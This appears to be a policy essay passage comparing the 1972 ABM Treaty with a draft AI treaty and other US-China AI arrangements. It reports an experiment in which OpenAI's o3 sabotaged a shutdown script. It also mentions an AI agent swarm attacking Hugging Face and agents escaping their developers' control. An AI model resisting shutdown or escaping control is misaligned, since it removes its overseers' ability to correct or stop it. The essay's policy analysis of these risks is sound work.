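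The Treaty of Versailles is a good example of why detecting a violation is not enough. The ABM Treaty fits that argument less well, because the United States detected the Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk and no nationwide Soviet defence ever appeared.

Their policy also does nothing about the danger that a country's own AI might escape its control. Their paper describes an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown. They conclude from such results that controlling the spread of AI is important, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to move fast.

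### Using the American lead to get a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes that China will not sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. It therefore proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress, and give up that threat if both countries agree to slow down.

The approach has a precedent in Safeguard, which the Nixon administration defended in Congress as a bargaining chip for the talks with Moscow. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about the half-life of American control over chips, the threat will lose perhaps half its force within a decade, so Washington would do better to trade the advantage away soon, while it is still valuable.

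Pressure may instead convince China that it has to catch up no matter what. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach could provoke a conflict and undo progress towards a global safety framework. Some Chinese engineers already think this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who regrets joining a "cruel arms race" but doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone.

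Chinese officials may also draw their own conclusions from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

An agreement would depend on whether Beijing believed that the pressure would stop once it signed. In 1972 the Soviet Union could see that Safeguard was limited to the agreed sites. But the next American administration could break a promise to keep selling chips, so China would probably want to build a stockpile first, or to receive more chips with each step of the slowdown.

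### Shared fear of losing control

A third argument for restraint applies even if neither side wins concessions. If advanced AI might escape human control, it also endangers the country that builds it first. Amodei gives this as a reason to slow down. He worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well.

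American companies alone could not safely provide the year or two that Amodei wants. In a passage that Bauschard discusses, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The present lead is too short for this, so his plan ends with democratic and authoritarian governments trying to coordinate, "to the extent this is possible".

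Chinese officials have also spoken of a common danger. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government published in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But neither the initiative nor the proposal commits China to slowing down. Dodge and Hochberg see the organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules, and Goldstein thinks China is interested in safeguards largely because they would reduce the American lead.

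A simple game shows how much a shared danger could change the incentive to race. Suppose the country that takes the lead gains 10 and the other loses 10, and that each loses 90 if control of AI is lost. The chance of losing control is 15 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do, because competitors cut corners. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning. The table gives one country's expected result.

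| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0 | −22 |
| **Country races** | −5 | −18 |

Racing alone gives an 85 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 15 per cent chance of losing 90, which averages −5. A country that expects its rival to hold back should therefore hold back too. But if it expects the rival to race, it should also race, because racing then yields −18 and holding back yields −22. The two countries don't have to like each other for restraint to work, but each needs good evidence of what the other is doing. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) bases its case for a deal on mutual self-interest instead of trust, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

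The result depends on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. With these numbers, racing alone becomes worthwhile if the chance of losing control is below 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, racing alone brings an average gain of 5. One government that thinks the danger is small is enough to ruin the deal, even if the other is terrified.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 made fear of nuclear war a shared experience. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that nuclear negotiations had achieved nothing substantial before the crisis but produced a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it. It adds that Chinese leaders have been through nothing similar. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human should always make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not require either country to slow its work on AI.

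The Hugging Face attack has not yet had an effect like that of the Cuban crisis. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. García Herrero concluded that neither government intended to slow down. Prescott warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that people may remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

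Amodei's language about China may make negotiation harder. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after he has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". But Nixon's aides thought no better of the Soviet Union, and some supported the ABM Treaty because they distrusted the Soviets.

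### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. If one state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, so a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals might begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

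Threatening to attack data centres is attractive because no government has to sign anything or trust a rival's inspectors. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so the threat is believable. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the likely steps of escalation clear in advance, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The main objection is that sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must recognise a dangerous project while it is still running, which satellites cannot do. A nuclear power, by contrast, can wait to retaliate until it has been attacked, and a nuclear attack is unmistakable. A government that sabotages a project too early may start a war with a nuclear power over a system that was not dangerous, but if it waits too long, the developer may already have copied the finished model elsewhere.

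Sabotage therefore requires much the same information as a treaty on training runs, but gives the other side a strong reason to hide it. The threat of sabotage might still be useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement. If it replaced an agreement, each government's safety would depend on its rival's spies being accurate.

### How much the hardware explains

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, helps separate the influence of hardware from that of interests. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them when it already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union also signed the convention, but then secretly expanded its own programme. Biological weapons were much harder to observe than missile defences, and the American belief that they were not worth having did not stop Soviet scientists from making them.

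Missile defences were visible, which made cheating hard to hide and allowed two governments that distrusted each other to do without inspectors. But both governments wanted limits because the defences were expensive and of doubtful value, not because they were easy to monitor. The Senate's refusal to fund them also pushed Washington towards limits. The treaty ended when Washington's estimate of their value rose.

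The hardware seems to better explain how the ABM Treaty worked than why the two sides signed it, though there are too few cases to say exactly how much credit it deserves. Better ways of monitoring chips could make an AI treaty easier to keep, but they would not persuade a government to sign one if it believed it was about to win.

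## A draft AI treaty compared with the ABM Treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. It appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The treaty has fifteen articles and would start as a deal between the United States and China that other countries could join. If AI's differences from missile defence made ABM-style limits impossible, at least one of the articles needed to set those limits would be impossible to write.

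### The draft's terms

Article I of the draft bans superintelligence, which Article II defines as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a model for this ability. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. The ABM Treaty similarly counted any missile as an ABM interceptor if its type had been tested in that role.

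The limits on training apply to each run:

- Up to 10^22 operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must first report all its code and data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- For further training of an existing model, the ceiling is 10^23.

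A technical body can grant exemptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

These ceilings are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold in California's SB 53 is a hundred times higher than the draft's ceiling. If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, then in about two and a half years a model trained within the ceiling could match one trained today with a hundred times as many operations. The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that could escape monitoring, and better AI chips or ways of making them. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research.

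The hardware rules cover any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep such chips, but only in declared facilities. Governments would have 120 days to find and register them all, and would update the register every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, much as the 1972 ABM Treaty counted mothballed launchers.

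Inspectors would continuously check what the declared chips were doing, using cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### The nine mechanisms side by side

Every ABM mechanism has some counterpart in the draft, though a few of the pairings are loose.

| ABM Treaty | Draft agreement | What the draft's rule limits | Intrusion |
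|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Caps on launchers and interceptors | Ceilings of 10^24 and 10^23 operations | Activity | Very high: inspectors see code and data |
| 2. Limits on location | Groups of more than 16 H100s only in declared facilities | Input | High: registers and site visits |
| 3. Limits on radars | Monitoring of chip factories, with an optional cap on yearly output | Input | High: tracking from factory to data centre |
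| 4. Bans on mobile and space-based types | Restrictions on research into better training and chips | Activity | Very high: interviews with researchers, checks on their jobs |
| 5. Rules for non-ABM equipment | Monitoring of chips that do permitted work | Activity | Very high: continuous checks on site |
| 6. Ban on transfers | Presumption against selling chips or chip-making machines to outsiders | Input | Moderate: approval of each sale |
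| 7. National technical means | The same, plus inspections and protection for whistleblowers | Nothing directly | High |
| 8. Consultative commission | Answers within five days, then an Executive Council | Nothing directly | Low, unless an inspection follows |
| 9. Amendment and withdrawal | Changes by consensus, exit on 12 months' notice | Inputs, on exit | Low until a state leaves, then very high |

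None of the nine restricts a model's capabilities. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but they think nobody can predict that before training. The technical body would test finished models mainly to decide whether the thresholds needed changing.

The third step of the argument, which concludes that ABM-style limits cannot work because AI is different, is therefore too strong. The drafters could still write rules for AI, but its differences forced them to replace rules about visible objects with rules about what people do inside buildings, which are far more intrusive to check. The draft takes its promise not to interfere with satellites almost word for word from the ABM Treaty, but its inspections come from other agreements, such as START and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

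The draft's inspection rules also have a gap where inspections matter most, in the United States and China. Any party could ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, would have to approve each one by consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, and neither could be found in violation without its own vote.

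If the Council were deadlocked, a party with credible evidence could act alone. It would normally have to try sanctions or similar measures first, but as a last resort it could sabotage or bomb the site. The other parties would have promised not to retaliate. The ABM Treaty contained no penalties. A government that caught its rival cheating could leave the treaty and build more missiles, which was much safer than bombing a nuclear power.

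### Finding the chips in time

The drafters estimate how long officials would need to register clusters of different sizes, and how long each cluster would take to reach 10^24 operations. The last column shows how long each would take, at the same speed, to reach the lower ceiling for existing models.

| H100s in the cluster | Registered by | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
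| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 73 days |

Officials would find most of the smaller clusters just before they could complete an illegal run from scratch. The largest could finish sooner, but governments already know where those are. The schedule works less well against further training of existing models. Someone with 100 hidden H100s could train an open-weight model up to the 10^23 ceiling in 12 days, almost three months before officials expected to find the chips. The estimate for the smallest clusters also conflicts with Article V, which gives governments 120 days to find them all.

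New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Most of these factories are in Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### What the drafters concede

The drafters accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, risking leaks of secrets and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They answer that superintelligence would be worse, because it might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That is a good reply only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a treaty.

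The drafters also concede that a country that cheated under their plan could break out quickly. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters keep the chips because existing models are useful, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time. Small research projects would be harder to catch. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and intelligence agencies might track many of them, but a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers could escape notice.

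One of the draft's assumptions has already failed. In August 2025 the draft assumed that existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people keep using the models. METR has since found that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Under the draft, models capable of advancing AI research could keep running on declared chips, and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from ordinary programming. The draft warned that this kind of monitoring would be more invasive and might become impossible if governments waited too long.

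The draft treaty's drafters say that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the same is true of many policies until there is a crisis or a surge of public support.

### A private place to ask questions

The Standing Consultative Commission's work did not depend on any particular kind of hardware. Two delegations met in Geneva, usually twice a year. Rules that the governments adopted in 1973 made the meetings private and barred each side from publishing the proceedings without the other's consent. A government could therefore explain a suspicious test without embarrassing itself at home.

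According to the State Department, the commission could hear each side's voluntary explanations, discuss interference with satellites, settle how to dismantle equipment, and consider new interpretations or amendments. The governments could still use other channels.

For example, in 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar to track long-range missiles in flight. This could have counted as testing "in an ABM mode". The United States raised the matter in the commission in 1975. The Soviet delegation denied any violation, but the activity soon stopped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a fuller definition of such tests. The commission was less successful with the radar near Krasnoyarsk, which Soviet officials said for years was for tracking satellites.

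The United States and China could set up a similar commission for AI before agreeing on any limits. It would have less to discuss at first, because satellites can detect little of what happens in a data centre, whereas the question raised in 1975 came from American sensor data. The two sides would depend more on spies, voluntary disclosures, and incidents too large to hide, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

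The draft agreement would speed up this process. A government would have to acknowledge a rival's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the concern would go to the Executive Council and the head of the technical body as well, which would make a quiet explanation harder. Challenge inspectors could pass on only what was relevant to the agreement, but the technical body would have to share everything it received with both Washington and Beijing. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with Daley's idea of a monitoring system that reveals one fact and protects the rest.

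### Changing the rules

An amendment to the ABM Treaty took effect only after both countries ratified it. The 1974 Protocol, which simply removed one permitted site, took almost two years to enter into force. A compute threshold could become much less useful in that time.

The draft lets the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, so either superpower could restore the old, looser threshold by withholding approval. Agreed Statement D had the safer default, since a new kind of missile defence stayed out of service until both sides consented. The draft follows that example for new training methods, which a developer could not use in a run above 10^22 operations until they were on the approved list.

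Larger changes to the agreement would also take effect as soon as the Council agreed, without ratification. This would be fast, but the United States Senate would have to agree in advance to give up its usual say over treaty amendments.

### Is six months' notice enough?

A government leaving the ABM Treaty had to state in its notice the "extraordinary events" that led it to leave. On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, the American delegation said that failure to agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. No such agreement was in force five years later, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for another quarter of a century.

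Notice of withdrawal is useful if the other side can respond before the departing state gains an advantage. The time available to respond is the notice period plus the time needed to build what the treaty banned. For missile defences, construction took much longer than the notice period. The American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, but the United States did not install the first interceptor for its new national system in its Alaskan silo until July 2004, so Russia had more than two years after the notice expired before it faced any of the new interceptors.

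With AI, the second part could almost disappear. A site the size of Colossus 2 could complete 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, in about a day. During the notice period, a government could hire researchers, collect data and plan the training run, then start it when its obligations ended. Its rival could prepare too, so six months' notice might only set the date when a race begins. The draft extends the notice period to a year, which adds only six months.

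Six months' notice is therefore too short for an AI treaty that leaves large data centres intact. It might be enough if a departing state still needed years to build them, and the draft tries to bring this about. During the twelve-month notice period, the state would have to ship its covered chips and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. If it pursued superintelligence after leaving, it would still be open to sanctions or attack. The drafters say these terms go beyond any precedent they could readily find.

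A small country might comply, but the United States or China probably would not. A government that leaves because its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to destroy the equipment it needs to protect them. A departing superpower might also obstruct the process, since the withdrawal article does not suspend its vote on the Council. The drafters mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

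The drafters also suggest alternatives that would need less cooperation. Each superpower could have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. Either would lengthen the time to breakout, but would also let a rival shut down much of a country's computing during a crisis. The drafters think chip controls secure enough to resist a capable government are two to five years away.

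A harsh exit clause could also encourage secret cheating, because a government that expected to lose its chips if it withdrew would have more reason to stay in the treaty and break the rules. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, was easy to leave, which allowed the United States to withdraw openly.

### What governments and companies had accepted by December 2026

The commitments that governments and companies made in late 2026 were almost entirely voluntary, so they needed no exit clause. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology report in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the September summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November.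 They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

The name is misleading. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and that the Chinese statement calls the talks the "AI Dialogue". On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

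On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack other systems. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Amodei signed it but called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

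Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States and China did not.

| | Limits | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Each side's satellites | None |
| MIRI's draft | Yes | Satellites and inspectors | Sanctions, loss of chips, force |
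| US–China dialogue and channel | None | None | None |
| White House accord | No common limit, but a promise to prevent hacking | Company staff, outside auditors and boards | None |
| Paris Call | No common limits | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | None reported |

Unlike the ABM Treaty, these commitments set no limits that each rival can check for itself. The White House accord comes closest to having a check, but its auditors report to the companies' own boards, and China has no part in it.

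### Confidence-building without limits

Lonergan argues that the arrangements between the United States and China are confidence-building measures, not arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI and have no verification or enforcement. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and see more of what the other is doing, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to turn into a conflict. Bessent had proposed the dialogue to Chinese vice premier He Lifeng before the summit, and described its purpose as moving "from opaque to more transparency".

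Such measures can appeal to countries that do not intend to slow down. Lonergan quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins", and points out that AI is central to China's latest five-year plan. Yet both governments worry about AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts.

The superpowers took a similar step in September 1971, eight months before they signed the ABM Treaty. They agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give advance notice of tests in which missiles would fly beyond their own territory towards the other country. The agreement specified which events required a message but did not limit any weapons.

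MIRI imagines a comparable path to its treaty. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The channel announced in September fits the second stage, but the governments have not announced the disclosures or notices.

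The two governments could make the channel more useful by agreeing on what should trigger an alert. An obvious case is an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control and is attacking computers in the other country. Without an alert, the government under attack would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate, and the other government might hesitate to admit that one of its companies had lost control.
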